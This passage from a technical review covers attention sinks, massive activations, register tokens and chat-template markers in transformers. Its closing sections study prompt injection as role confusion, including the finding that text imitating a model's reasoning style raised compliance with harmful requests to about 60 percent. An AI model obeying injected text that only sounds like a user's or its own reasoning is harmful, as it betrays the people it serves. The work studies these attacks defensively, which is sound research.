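The input is a BOS token followed by tokens with random content, one of which is the trigger. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens so far except BOS, and at every other position it must output zero. Ran-Milo shows that if a single softmax attention layer does this with a small enough worst-case error, then almost all of the attention at every non-trigger position goes to BOS. More exactly, for any $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ there is an error level below which, with probability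 at least $1-\delta$, the weight on BOS is at least $1-\varepsilon$ at all of these positions.

The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that at some ordinary position a noticeable part of the weight falls on tokens other than BOS.
2. The output there must be zero, so the value vectors of those tokens must be close to zero.
3. The same value vectors have to supply the average at the trigger. If they are close to zero, two inputs with different content produce nearly the same output there, although the correct answers differ.
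4. The error is then large, so the weight cannot have fallen on those tokens. Since the weights sum to one, it must be on BOS.

The theorem assumes a simplified layer with one head and no MLP, content drawn from a continuous distribution, and special entries in each vector that identify BOS and the trigger. For models with several layers, it guarantees only that a sink appears in at least one layer and at one position, without specifying where. In a trained model with four layers of four heads, Ran-Milo found a head with almost no attention on BOS alongside others with strong sinks.

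The proof also requires that the attention weights add up to at least some fixed positive amount, and that adding another token never raises the weight on an existing one. Softmax meets both conditions. ReLU attention fails the first because it sets negative scores to zero and doesn't force the weights to a fixed total, so it can give every token a weight of zero. Ran-Milo constructs a ReLU layer that solves the task perfectly with no attention on BOS. Small ReLU models trained on the task formed no sinks either.

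The theorem shows that when a softmax head outputs nothing, some token must still receive its attention weight. It can't show whether sinks in real models carry information, because the task gives the BOS token no content and makes zero the correct default output. Ran-Milo leaves open whether other tokens that are always present, such as the marker that starts a model's reasoning, behave the same way.

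### Sinks without massive activations

In most trained models, sinks occur together with massive activations. In Llama-3-8B, between 85 and 100 percent of heads normally have a sink. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the first MLP's output at the BOS token, the massive activations and every sink disappeared.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues show that a model trained differently can have attention sinks without massive activations. Their standard model had sinks in 46 percent of heads, a largest activation of 3,818 and a perplexity of 10.1. Adding a normalisation step after each block reduced the largest activation to 520, while sinks remained in 45 percent of heads. A variant that also restricts the input normalisation to queries and keys had a largest activation of 92 and sinks in 42 percent of heads. Replacing normalisation with a squashing function gave a largest activation of 153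 and sinks in 61 percent of heads, in line with what Owen and colleagues saw in a smaller model. Perplexity in the three variants stayed between 9.8 and 10.0.

Massive activations can also occur with few sinks. The model with the loss restricted to positions from 1,024 to 4,096 had few sinks, but its largest activation was 38,470, ten times the standard model's. Sinks thus don't require massive activations, and Llama-3-8B's sinks depend on them only because of how the model learned to build sinks. The length of the keys and queries seems to matter more. When they had only 8 numbers per head instead of 128, the share of sink heads dropped to 4 percent. Sun, Canziani and colleagues attribute this drop to geometry, since a short key leaves little room to separate the sink from ordinary tokens.

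### Giving each head an off switch

If sinks exist because heads cannot switch themselves off, a model with a real switch should not form them. Alibaba's Qwen team ran this test at scale. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied the output $o_i$ of each head by a gate that depends on the current token's vector $x_i$:

$$o_i' = o_i \odot \sigma(W_g\, x_i) .$$

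The function $\sigma$ produces numbers between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. A gate near zero reduces the head's output at that position to nearly zero, wherever the head attends. The experiments compared several kinds of gate in models with 15 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens. The activation figures in the table are each layer's largest value, averaged over the layers.

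| Gate | Attention to first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| One for every number in a head's output | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| One per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| On the values, before attention | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| Learned but the same for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| Unable to go below one half | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

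The last row is the strongest evidence for this view. Its gate can only halve a head's output, not silence it, and the sink stays almost as strong as before. A gate on the values also fails to replace the sink, because it depends on the token that receives the attention and so can't silence a head for one query and not for another. But it does remove most of the massive activations, which is further evidence that sinks can occur without them.

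The best gate raised accuracy from 58.8 to 60.8 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 52.9 to 55.3 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This doesn't prove that sinks were harmful, since the gate that couldn't go below one half also lowered perplexity while leaving the sink in place. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the gate's non-linearity, which lets a head compute more complicated functions. Gated and ordinary models were also almost equal on texts of 32,000 tokens, the longest they had trained on. A large gap opened only when the researchers extended both to 128,000 tokens, where the gated model scored 59 on a long-text test and the ordinary model scored 32.

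Sun, Canziani and colleagues found the same pattern in their own models. When the gates depended on the current vector, using one per head cut the share of sink heads from 46 percent to 6 percent, and using one for each number in a head's output cut it to between 4 and 5 percent, at nearly the same perplexity. A single gate shared by all heads left it at 31 percent. Gates that depended only on position, or on nothing, left it above 40 percent. To remove most sinks, a gate therefore has to respond to what the model is currently processing, as a sink does.

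### A learned term in the denominator

In the gpt-oss models, the extra term in the softmax denominator is a different kind of switch. It works as though there were one more token, with a learned score $b$:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}} .$$

As *Heads of Security* (2026) explains, the model discards $b$'s share of the weight and doesn't scale up the rest. If $b$ is 9 and a thousand tokens have a score of 0, those tokens share 11 percent of the weight, as in the example with a sink. The head adds very little to the output, and no token in the text has to absorb the other 89 percent. Gu and colleagues found in small models that an extra key with a value of zero takes over the sink from the first token, so one might expect $b$ to do the same.

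Reports on gpt-oss conflict. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) finds no sinks on actual tokens and no massive activations, only certain dimensions of the residual stream that are large at many positions. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues find massive activations at the first token of gpt-oss-20b and sinks there, mostly in the middle layers. The sinks appear and disappear from one layer to the next, probably because every second layer can attend only to the latest 128 tokens. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that the learned term doesn't fully replace the sink because it has no value vector. The term can silence a head but can't add a constant to the output, which the model may use the first token to do.

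If Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues are right, some sinks survive even when heads can switch off, so those sinks do more than let heads do nothing. But a constant contribution still carries no information about the text. gpt-oss also provides no test of how the learned term affects quality, because both published models have it in every head.

### Outliers in a protected channel

The experiments with gates suggest that massive activations are dispensable. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, Vemula (2026) changed the model in a different way and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The residual stream serves both as working memory, which later layers may overwrite, and as the source of the model's prediction. Perhaps models create huge, stable values because they have no protected place to store information. Vemula therefore split the stream into a scratchpad that layers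 can write to and erase, and a protected channel that layers can only add to and from which the model reads its prediction.

The outliers reappeared inside the protected channel. In models with 290 million parameters, the main measure, the average size of the largest dimension divided by that of a typical one, fell from 28 in an ordinary transformer to 7 in the protected channel. But the values there were more concentrated on the first token, where the leading dimension was 3.4 times its average over all tokens, compared with 1.0 in the ordinary model. When Vemula penalised the model more heavily for writing to the channel, that ratio rose to 4.7. Models with 160 million parameters gave similar results. Quality hardly differed between designs, with perplexities from 55 to 58 at the larger size.

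Vemula takes this as evidence that models need these outliers, but there are reasons for caution. A concentration of 1.0 means that the ordinary model's outlier was no larger at the first token than elsewhere, so it resembles an outlier feature more than a massive activation. The larger models also predicted text worse than the smaller ones, which had a perplexity of about 41, so they probably performed far below their potential. Normalising the queries and keys in the same experiment lowered the concentration to 0.13 without reducing quality, which is hard to explain if the model needs a large value at the first token.

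The result is also compatible with the no-op account. A protected channel gives a model a place to store its answer, but it does not give a head a way to switch off. If large values at the first token help heads do nothing, those values should not disappear just because the model has a protected channel. Vemula measured activations but not attention, so the experiment does not show whether the returning outliers served as sinks.

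### What this would mean for message markers

For the sink at the start of a conversation, part of the no-op view follows from the architecture alone. The first token can attend only to itself, so its vectors in every layer depend only on the token and its position. A Qwen chat always starts with the same reserved token, so that token's keys and values are identical in every conversation. They can't hold any information about who wrote the later messages or what the system message contains.

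A later marker can carry information from earlier text, but if it also lets a head do nothing, heavy attention to it isn't evidence that the model is using it to identify the speaker. A more useful measure is the attention weight multiplied by the length of the value vector. If the usual length is 1, a sink with 89 percent of the weight and a value vector one-fiftieth as long contributes about 0.02, while the ordinary tokens together could contribute up to 0.11.

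Changes in attention would be equally easy to misread. If the sink in the earlier example keeps its score of 9 while the number of ordinary tokens grows from 1,000 to 100,000, its share of attention drops from 89 percent to 7 percent. An opening marker could therefore receive less attention in a long conversation just because there are more tokens, even if no information about roles has been lost.

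The experiments with gates don't show whether sinks matter for telling speakers apart. Qiu et al. and Sun, Canziani et al. judged their models by perplexity, general knowledge, mathematics and similar tests. Gates could leave all of these scores unchanged and still make a model better or worse at telling a user's request from a tool's output.

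## The view that structural tokens store and pass on information

A structural token doesn't represent a word or a piece of an image, so a model can overwrite the vector at its position with other information, such as a summary of what it has read. Other positions can then retrieve that information through attention. On this view, a sink draws attention because its value vector is useful. The no-op account predicts that replacing this vector with zeros will change little. If the sink stores information, the same replacement should make the model perform worse, and substituting a vector from a different input should change the output.

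### Register tokens in vision transformers

The idea that transformers store information in spare tokens became prominent through vision models. A vision transformer cuts an image into small square patches and treats each patch as a token. It usually has one more token, the class token, whose final vector describes the whole image. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) examined DINOv2, a Meta model trained on unlabelled images. In its largest version, about 2 percent of patch tokens had vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These tokens mostly came from plain background patches that closely resembled their neighbours. They became distinct around layer 15 of 40 and appeared only in the three largest of six model sizes.

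Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on both kinds of patch token.

| What the probe reads from one token | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch in the image | 41.7% correct | 22.8% correct |
| Pixels of the patch (error, lower is better) | 18.4 | 25.2 |
| Type of aircraft in the image | 17.1% correct | 79.1% correct |
| Model of car in the image | 10.8% correct | 85.2% correct |
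| ImageNet category (1,000 kinds of object) | 65.8% correct | 69.0% correct |

The high-norm patches had lost much of their local detail, but just one, often from the background, was usually enough to identify the aircraft or car elsewhere in the image. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large models learn to recognize redundant patches and use them to store and process information about the whole image.

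When the model uses patches this way, it loses detail that it needs for tasks such as outlining objects. Darcet and colleagues therefore added a few learned tokens that correspond to no part of the image. They called these tokens registers, a term for the small memory slots in a processor. In models trained with registers, the high-norm patches disappeared. DINOv2's score for labelling every pixel of a scene rose from 46.6 to 47.9, and a method that locates objects using the model's internal features succeeded on 55.4 percent of images instead of 35.3. But with OpenCLIP, a model trained on images and captions, that method's success rate fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1 percent.

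Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, obtained much the same effect without retraining. In OpenCLIP, fewer than ten neurons in one MLP seem to drive the long vectors, much as a few sink neurons do in Llama-2. Jiang and colleagues added a blank token to the input, copied each of these neurons' highest activation to it and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The long vector then formed at the blank token instead of at the image patches. When they did the same in DINOv2, a probe on the new token identified the ImageNet category 84.5 percent of the time, the same rate as a probe on the original high-norm patches. A probe on a patch from the centre of the image was right 73.3 percent of the time.

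Moving the long vectors also confirmed that they erase local detail. CLIP, the model that OpenCLIP reproduces, often misclassifies an object when someone has written a misleading word across it. Jiang and colleagues reduced these errors from 50.5 percent of test images to 7.5 percent by moving the long vectors onto the writing.

OpenCLIP needs these vectors somewhere, because its accuracy at naming images fell by about 20 percent when Jiang and colleagues silenced the neurons instead of moving their activity. However, they report that a bias added to the attention layers can replace the token. The model may therefore need something that works like a constant, even though a probe can read a description of the image from the token that supplies it.

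### Information that is present but hardly used

A probe can show that a register contains information about the image, but not that other tokens receive it. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, tested this by changing what sinks pass on. They distinguish two kinds of sink that look identical in a map of attention weights. One has a value vector near zero and lets a head do nothing. The other has a value vector $v_s$ of ordinary length. If token $i$ gives the sink a weight $a_{is}$ close to one, the head adds approximately

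$$a_{is}\, v_s$$

to that token. Every token that attends to the sink receives nearly the same vector, so Fesser and colleagues call this a broadcast.

The largest DINOv2 model has both kinds of attention sink. Many sinks in its early and middle layers had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, while a second group, mostly in deeper layers, had value vectors of ordinary length. Setting the sinks' value vectors to zero barely changed the model's final patch vectors for the first kind but changed them substantially for the second. The no-op account therefore holds for only some of the model's heads.

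Fesser and colleagues then replaced the value vector of a broadcast sink with one from the same head processing a different image. If the sink had been passing on a description of its own image, this swap should have done serious damage. It did much less damage than inserting the value vector of an ordinary token. In the heads they tested, the broadcast was mostly the same for every image. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the storage view, at least for these heads.

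They also trained vision models with gates that let each head switch itself off. The number of do-nothing sinks per image fell from 0.25 to zero, but the number of broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. By contrast, the language models with gates described above had few sinks left at the first token. The difference might come from the direction of attention, since an image patch can gather information from the whole image, while the first token of a text can't gather any from the tokens after it. Some newer designs deliberately use registers to pass on information. *VGGT-Ω* (2026) adds registers to each image in a sequence, uses them to exchange information between images and keeps them for later tasks.

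### Catch, tag and release

A broadcast can be useful even if it describes nothing, because it marks the tokens that receive it as a group. *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) compares this to the way biologists catch, tag and release fish to track them. Some tokens attend to a sink, and the head tags them by adding the sink's value vector to each one. Later layers can then recognise the tag in the residual stream.

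They show how this could work with a two-layer model that averages the numbers after a separator. For the input 5, 7, separator, 2, 4, the answer is 3. Each token enters as a pair, with its value first and then a tag that distinguishes numbers from the separator. A number $x$ enters as $(x, -1)$, and the separator enters as $(0, -s)$, where $s$ is large, say 100.

1. In the first layer, the score between two tokens is the dot product of their pairs. The numbers 2 and 4 each have a score of 100 with the separator and at most 29 with any number, so the separator gets almost all of their attention. The 5 and the 7 come before the separator and cannot attend to it.
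2. The value vector is $(0, 100)$ for the separator and $(0, 1)$ for a number. After the head adds what each token has received, 2 and 4 have become $(2, 99)$ and $(4, 99)$, while 5 and 7 have become $(5, 0)$ and $(7, 0)$. The separator attends to itself, which cancels its own tag and leaves $(0, 0)$.
3. In the second layer, the last token's score with any token is proportional to that token's tag. The 2 and the 4 share the attention equally and the others get almost none. This layer's value vectors contain only the numbers, so the output is the average of 2 and 4.

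As $s$ grows, the output approaches the exact average for any list of numbers. Zhang, Khan and Papyan describe the mechanism as necessary for such tasks, but their theorem starts from weights that already implement it. It proves that tagging is sufficient but doesn't rule out other solutions.

Their real-model evidence comes from Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium. For the first step, they show a head in layer 3 with two separate sinks, each attracting attention from later tokens. For the second, they plot the main directions of variation in the attention output, where tokens cluster according to the sink they attended to. This clustering is almost inevitable, because tokens that give nearly all their attention to the same sink receive nearly the same vector. The third step is more informative. Similar clusters were still visible at layer 17, so the tags had survived many layers of processing, but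 the clusters alone do not show that later layers use the tags.

To test whether they do, Zhang, Khan and Papyan compared three ways of compressing Phi-3 Medium by half. One method, OATS, is designed to preserve the simple large-scale patterns in the weight matrices that produce sinks. The other two lost some of the sinks. With no worked examples in the prompt, the three compressed models scored about the same on MMLU. As the number of examples rose to five, the OATS model began to score higher than the others, one of which did not improve at all. One would expect this result if tags help a model keep the examples apart. However, the methods differ in more than their effect on sinks, so other damage from compression could also explain the gap.

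This account is compatible with the no-op view, because Zhang, Khan and Papyan apply it to sinks that form later in a text and accept earlier explanations for the sink at the first token. The two kinds of sink need value vectors of different sizes, since a tag must be large enough for later layers to detect and a no-op needs a vector close to zero.

A marker at the start of a message could tag all the tokens in that message. In some attention head, each token would attend to the marker, and the head would add the same vector to each. The head would have to favor the nearest marker over earlier ones, which the position encoding could make possible. The tag would also have to differ between roles to identify the speaker and not just the message. In Qwen's format, the role word would therefore be a better source for the tag than the opening token before it. A marker with massive activations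 would be a poor source because its value vector is nearly constant. One could test for tagging by replacing a marker's value vectors with those from another speaker's message and checking whether later layers treat the whole message differently.

### Chat-template tokens in image generators

Image generators provide the most detailed evidence that chat-template tokens can act as registers. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, studied Alibaba's Qwen-Image, which consists of two networks. A language model reads the user's description inside a chat template and passes its final vectors to a diffusion transformer, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. In each of the diffusion transformer's 60 layers, text and image tokens can all attend to one another.

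The software discards the beginning of the template but keeps the five tokens after the description. These are the token that closes the user's message, a line break, the token that opens the next message, the word "assistant" and a second line break. On GenEval, a test with 553 short descriptions, these five tokens received 76 percent of the attention from image tokens to text tokens. The closing token received more attention than any other text token in 54 percent of all combinations of step, layer and head.

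On DPG-Bench, the share fell to 29 percent because descriptions average 82 tokens instead of 8. Each template token still received about seven times as much attention as each description token. Even on GenEval, about three quarters of the image tokens' total attention went to other image tokens rather than to text.

Li and colleagues first checked what the five template tokens contain when they arrive from the language model. Replacing them with the template tokens from another description barely changed the picture. They then averaged the template tokens over 100 descriptions and used the average in place of the template tokens of 40 other descriptions. The median similarity to the original picture was 0.99, where 1 means identical. A few pictures changed, sometimes into a portrait of a person, which is also what the model draws when it receives no description. The template tokens therefore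 carry very little information about the picture when they enter the diffusion transformer.

The same tokens matter much more inside it. When Li and colleagues asked for an apple and prevented the template tokens from attending to the description, the apple still appeared. Preventing the template tokens from attending to the image in only the first layer also had little effect, but doing so in the first two layers made the apple disappear. They infer that the image tokens absorb the description's meaning in the first layer, the template tokens get it from the image tokens in the second, and the image tokens attend to the template tokens from then on.

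A second experiment used two runs of the model, one drawing an apple and the other a banana. Li and colleagues copied the queries, keys and values of individual attention heads from the banana run into the apple run. When they started with the heads that attend least to the description, the apple became a banana after they had copied about 18 percent of the 1,440 heads. When they started with the heads that attend most to the description, no banana appeared and the picture drifted towards the default portrait. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the object depended on heads that read the description.

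This shows that the heads that attend most to the description are not the ones that maintain the object, but not that the template tokens maintain it. A head that doesn't attend to the description may be attending to the image instead of the template, and the transplant also replaced the image tokens' own queries, keys and values.

A narrower version of the experiment addresses this problem by copying everything at one group of tokens and leaving the image tokens unchanged. Copying the description's tokens from the banana run changed little until almost every layer was included. Copying the template tokens disrupted the apple with only a fraction of the layers included, but never produced a banana, as it should have if the template tokens alone determined which object appears. Li and colleagues accept that the description's tokens and especially the image tokens carry part of the object's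 identity. The template tokens help keep the object in place but are not enough to specify it.

The timing also suggests that the effect comes from the image tokens. Attention to the template tokens is close to zero in the first layer and doesn't reach half its later level until layer 11. Yet transplanting heads from the first ten layers alone was enough to turn the apple into a banana.

In other generators, tokens that aren't reserved also attract this attention. FLUX.2, from Black Forest Labs, keeps its whole template, including a fixed system message. Template tokens received 92 percent of its image-to-text attention, and the ordinary word "that" in the system message was the leading sink, at 33 percent of the places measured. In Krea-2-Turbo, the leading sink was the line break after "assistant". These tokens are the same in every prompt, so the model can overwrite them without losing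 information.

Chat models can't use exactly this arrangement, because their tokens can't attend to later tokens. The markers that close messages are therefore better candidates for registers than the markers that open them.

### What the first token can be made to carry

In many language models, the first token receives the most attention but has access to the least context, because it can attend only to itself. *BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) removes this limit in a single layer by letting the first token attend to all the others while the model processes the prompt. The other tokens still attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, and the model needs no further training.

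To see what the first token had gathered, the researchers compared its vector with the average of the other tokens' vectors in each of 500 prompts, and tried to identify the prompt it came from. Guessing would succeed 0.2 percent of the time. At the best layer, the match was correct for 68 percent of prompts in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 97 percent in Qwen3-VL-8B. In these Qwen models, the token that opens the first message came to hold the summary.

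The summary also seems to help. With step-by-step reasoning, the change raised Llama-3.1-8B's average on four text benchmarks from 56.2 to 60.9 percent and Gemma-3-12B's from 68.0 to 70.8 percent. The gains were clearest on reasoning tasks. On QuAC, which asks a series of conversational questions about a passage, both models did at least as well when they answered directly without the change.

The reason scores improve is less clear. Once the first token holds a summary, later tokens attend to it less and to the rest of the prompt more, and that shift alone could raise scores. Llama's attention to the first token fell by 2 percentage points and Qwen3-VL's by 52, yet Llama gained more over the next-best method. This suggests that the content of the summary matters, but Zhu and colleagues point out that their measurements don't separate the two effects. Giving the model a summary from the wrong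 prompt would test this more directly.

A sink can be useful even when it passes on no information. *One Token Is Enough* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked text and fill in the words over several passes. Attention runs in both directions in these models, and their sinks move from one pass to the next. The researchers added a fixed token that every other token could attend to but that could attend only to itself. In a 500-million-parameter model, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a text, rose from 35.2 to 48.9 percent. When they forced the token's value vector to zero in every layer, so that it could pass on nothing, accuracy was 48.8 percent. Adding two or four such tokens was no better than adding one.

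The improvement from adding a new sink token is therefore not evidence that the token stores anything. This result also doesn't conflict with that of Zhu and colleagues, who added information to an existing sink. Because they modified the model, their experiment shows only what a first token could do for a language model.

### Decisions just before the reply

In text models, some of the best evidence that template tokens store information concerns refusals. Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, studied the template region, the fixed tokens between the end of a user's request and the start of the reply. They found that whether several chat models refuse a request depends heavily on information gathered in this region.

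*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al., 2025) found that the last token of the user's instruction mainly encodes whether the request is harmful, while the last template token mainly encodes whether the model will refuse. Steering showed that the two are distinct. Adding the harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless requests as harmful, while adding the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing the models' judgement of the request.

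Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar case outside chat formatting. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, its activations at the line break after the first line already represented words that could end the second. When the researchers suppressed the representation of one of these words, the model ended the second line with a different word.

All three findings fit the idea that models use structural tokens as registers, but they also have a simpler explanation. The model predicts the first token of its reply from the vector at the last position of the prompt, so by the final layer that vector has to favour either a refusal or an answer, whatever the token at that position is. In Qwen's template, that token is an ordinary line break. Finding the decision there is therefore not evidence that markers have a special function.

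A token's position could also explain the other results. The last token of an instruction is usually an ordinary word or punctuation mark, and it is the first position from which the model can attend to the whole request. The line break in the couplet ends one line, but it is also the last position before the model starts the next.

A chat template always puts the same tokens in the same place, so ordinary conversations can't show whether a marker's role depends on its identity or its position. An experiment could separate the two, for instance by inserting a few neutral words between the template and the reply. If the decision then appeared only at the last of these words, and changing the markers' vectors no longer affected the reply, position would be the better explanation. If changing a marker's vector still altered the reply, later tokens would have to be getting the decision from the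 marker through attention, as expected of a register.

Even a register of this kind would hold a decision about what to do next, not a record of who is speaking. One summary at the end of the prompt may be enough for a refusal, but to tell a user's request from a tool's output, a model needs separate information about each message, including those far back in the conversation.

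## The view that models recognise a speaker by style

A message's style, as well as its markers, can indicate where it came from, since requests, reasoning and web pages tend to read differently. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye and colleagues argue that models infer who is speaking mainly from how the text sounds, and usually rely on style when it conflicts with the markers. They write in the abstract, "To the model, sounding like a role is indistinguishable from being one." On this view, a model follows a command hidden in a web page because the command sounds like a user's, even though the markers label it as tool output.

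They use "style" to mean word choice and sentence structure, but their claim also covers plain statements about who wrote a text. Anyone who can put text into a conversation can supply these cues, but not the markers. Charles Ye, who comments on the LessWrong forum as charlescye, suspects that models learn much of this behaviour in pretraining, before they learn a chat template, and that it is hard to override with later training.

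### A probe that learns only the markers

A linear probe trained on real chats can't test this claim. In those chats, text inside user markers tends to read like a question or a request, and text inside reasoning markers tends to read like analysis, so the probe could do well just by detecting questions. If it gave a high user score to a question in a tool message, we couldn't tell whether the model represented the question as user text or the probe had only detected a question.

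Ye and colleagues therefore trained their role probes on text that belongs to no role. For each model, they took 250 passages of web text, up to 1,024 tokens long, and wrapped each one separately in the system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool markers. This gave 1,250 sequences, or about 1.28 million tokens. Because the same words appear under all five labels, the probe can learn only from how the markers affect the model's activations.

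The probe is a logistic regression with one output per role. If $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$, the score for role $r$ is

$$P(r \mid h_t) = \frac{e^{w_r \cdot h_t + b_r}}{\sum_{r'} e^{w_{r'} \cdot h_t + b_{r'}}},$$

where the vectors $w_r$ and the constants $b_r$ are what the probe learns. The researchers used only the activations at the words of the passage, not at the markers themselves. They trained a separate probe for each layer and mostly report the middle one. A token's user score is the probability that the probe assigns to the user role, and its reasoning and tool scores work the same way.

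In many templates, the answer comes after a block of reasoning inside the assistant's message, so a passage labelled as an answer would always appear later than the others. The researchers put random filler of varying length in the reasoning block and added matching filler at the start of the other sequences, so the probe couldn't identify an answer by its position or its distance from the reasoning marker.

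They accepted a probe only if it predicted the markers accurately on new web text and also identified the roles in real, correctly marked conversations. The first check shows that a probe can detect the markers from the model's representations of the words that follow them, at least when the style gives no hint of a role. The second shows that the probe works on dialogue, but it can't show whether the probe relies on style or markers, because the two agree in a normal conversation.

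### One conversation, three sets of markers

To separate the two cues, Ye and colleagues took a short conversation with gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes and changed only the markers. They ran it with the correct markers, with no markers, and with the whole conversation inside a single pair of user markers. The table gives the average score of each kind of text for its original role.

| Original role of the text | Correct markers | No markers | All inside user markers |
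|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| User | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Assistant | 96% | 92% | 92% |

With the correct markers, the probe separated the roles well. The reasoning score averaged 85 percent on the model's reasoning, 3 percent on the user's messages and 5 percent on the answers. Removing the markers made almost no difference, although the probe had learned only their effects. Something in the text itself, most likely its style, must therefore change the activations in much the same way as the markers do.

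The third condition put style and markers in conflict. The markers labelled all the text as the user's, yet the user score was only 2 percent for the reasoning and 1 percent for the answers.

The scores for all roles must add up to 100 percent, so the probe can't classify a token as having no role. Some role was bound to receive a high score even without markers, but this doesn't explain why the scores matched the original roles so closely.

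### The same conflict in four models

Ye and colleagues then repeated the test with 200 conversations and four open models. They kept the real users' messages but had each model generate its own replies, so that the assistant's text would be in that model's own style. They compared the scores under the correct markers with the scores when the whole conversation was inside tool markers, which resembles a request hidden in a web page.

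| Model | User score of user text, user markers | User score of user text, tool markers | Tool score of user text, tool markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Inside tool markers, the user's messages kept user scores of 76 to 88 percent (middle column). If markers determined the role, those scores would be near zero and the tool scores near 100 percent. The assistant's text was even less affected, with assistant scores of 85 to 98 percent inside tool markers.

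The markers still had some influence. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average user score was about 20 times the tool score under user markers, but only 4 times under tool markers. In gpt-oss-120b, the ratio fell from 23 to 8. Across the layers, text without markers often scored between the other two conditions. Ye and colleagues describe the markers as weak offsets to a stronger style signal. These models apparently combine markers and style, and give style more weight.

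### What a shared direction leaves open

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) explain in an extended write-up, *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)*, that role markers and writing style "project to the same linear direction", and that style does so much more strongly. This claim is weaker than the one in the abstract, because two things can look alike along one direction and still differ along others.

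Suppose a token's activation consists of just two numbers. Reasoning markers add 1 to both, while a reasoning-like style adds 3 to the first and nothing to the second.

- The probe trains on neutral text, where only the markers vary, so it learns to add the two numbers together.
- Text with the markers alone scores 2, text with the style alone scores 3, and text with both scores 5.
- Imitated reasoning without the right markers therefore outscores neutral text inside them, much as in the experiments.
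- Yet the second number is 1 whenever the markers are present and 0 otherwise, whatever the style.

A later layer that read only the second number could identify the markers perfectly. The probe would miss this because its training didn't reward it for ignoring style. The model would lose the distinction only if style could reproduce the markers' whole effect. The experiments don't measure whether it can, and according to a footnote in the paper, style and markers share a feature only "up to overlapping linear projections".

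Researchers could test this view by training a probe on text in which style and markers vary independently, for example using user requests and web pages, with some of each inside user markers and some inside tool markers. If the probe could identify the markers in new text, the model would represent them separately from style. The probe's training data also matters. Edelman and colleagues found that role probes trained on whole conversations were much better at detecting text that impersonates a user than those trained on single messages. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) reports mixed detection scores from role probes rebuilt for Qwen and Gemma models.

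### Text that imitates a model's reasoning

The probes measure only activations. To connect these to behaviour, Ye and colleagues used the fact that models normally act on the conclusions of their own reasoning without rechecking them. If a model recognises its reasoning by style, it should trust text that someone else wrote in the same style just as much.

In tests on 313 harmful requests, six OpenAI models complied with no more than 4 percent when the requests came alone or with standard attacks. When the user's message also contained a justification written in the style of the model's reasoning, average compliance rose to about 60 percent. Rates ranged from 17 percent for one GPT-5 model to more than 80 percent for three older models.

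Absurd justifications succeeded almost as often as plausible ones (60 percent of the time versus 63 percent). Ye and colleagues infer that the models treated the text as a conclusion they had already reached, rather than evaluating it as a claim from a user.

When the researchers had the same arguments reworded in ordinary prose, the success rate fell from 61 to 10 percent. In gpt-oss-20b, the average reasoning score of the added text fell from 79 to 29 percent, and its user score rose from 3 to 63 percent. The model's genuine reasoning averaged 68 percent, lower than the imitation before rewording, perhaps because the imitation exaggerated the typical features. Four rewordings that changed only some features of the style fell in between, with reasoning scores of 75, 65, 60 and 42 percent and success rates of 58, 42, 42 and 26 percent.

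This is good evidence that style affects behaviour, because the researchers changed the style and tried to keep the argument the same. It's weaker evidence that style works by changing the perceived role, because rewording a paragraph changes many other things too, including how confident it sounds and how closely it resembles the model's training data.

The same problem affects another of their results. Over 626 attempts with gpt-oss-20b, the success rate rose from 9 percent in the group with the lowest reasoning scores to 90 percent in the group with the highest. But half of the attempts used the original imitations and half used the reworded versions, so any other difference between the two versions could produce the same pattern.

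Mogford, who repeated the main experiments on gpt-oss-20b, found signs that other differences matter. About 95 percent of the difference in activations between the original and reworded texts lay outside the directions that the probe uses. Among texts of the same style, the reasoning score no longer predicted success. charlescye accepts that rewording also changes many other things, and suggests that scores within one style vary too little to reveal a relationship.

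The 95 percent figure is less damaging than it sounds. Mogford's role probe uses only 4 of the vector's 2,880 dimensions. If the figure refers to squared length, a random difference would have just 0.14 percent of its squared length in those dimensions, so 5 percent is about 36 times what chance would give. Rewording therefore does change the role reading, along with much else. The replication used only 16 harmful requests, so the absence of a relationship within each style is also uncertain.

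### Instructions that state their own source

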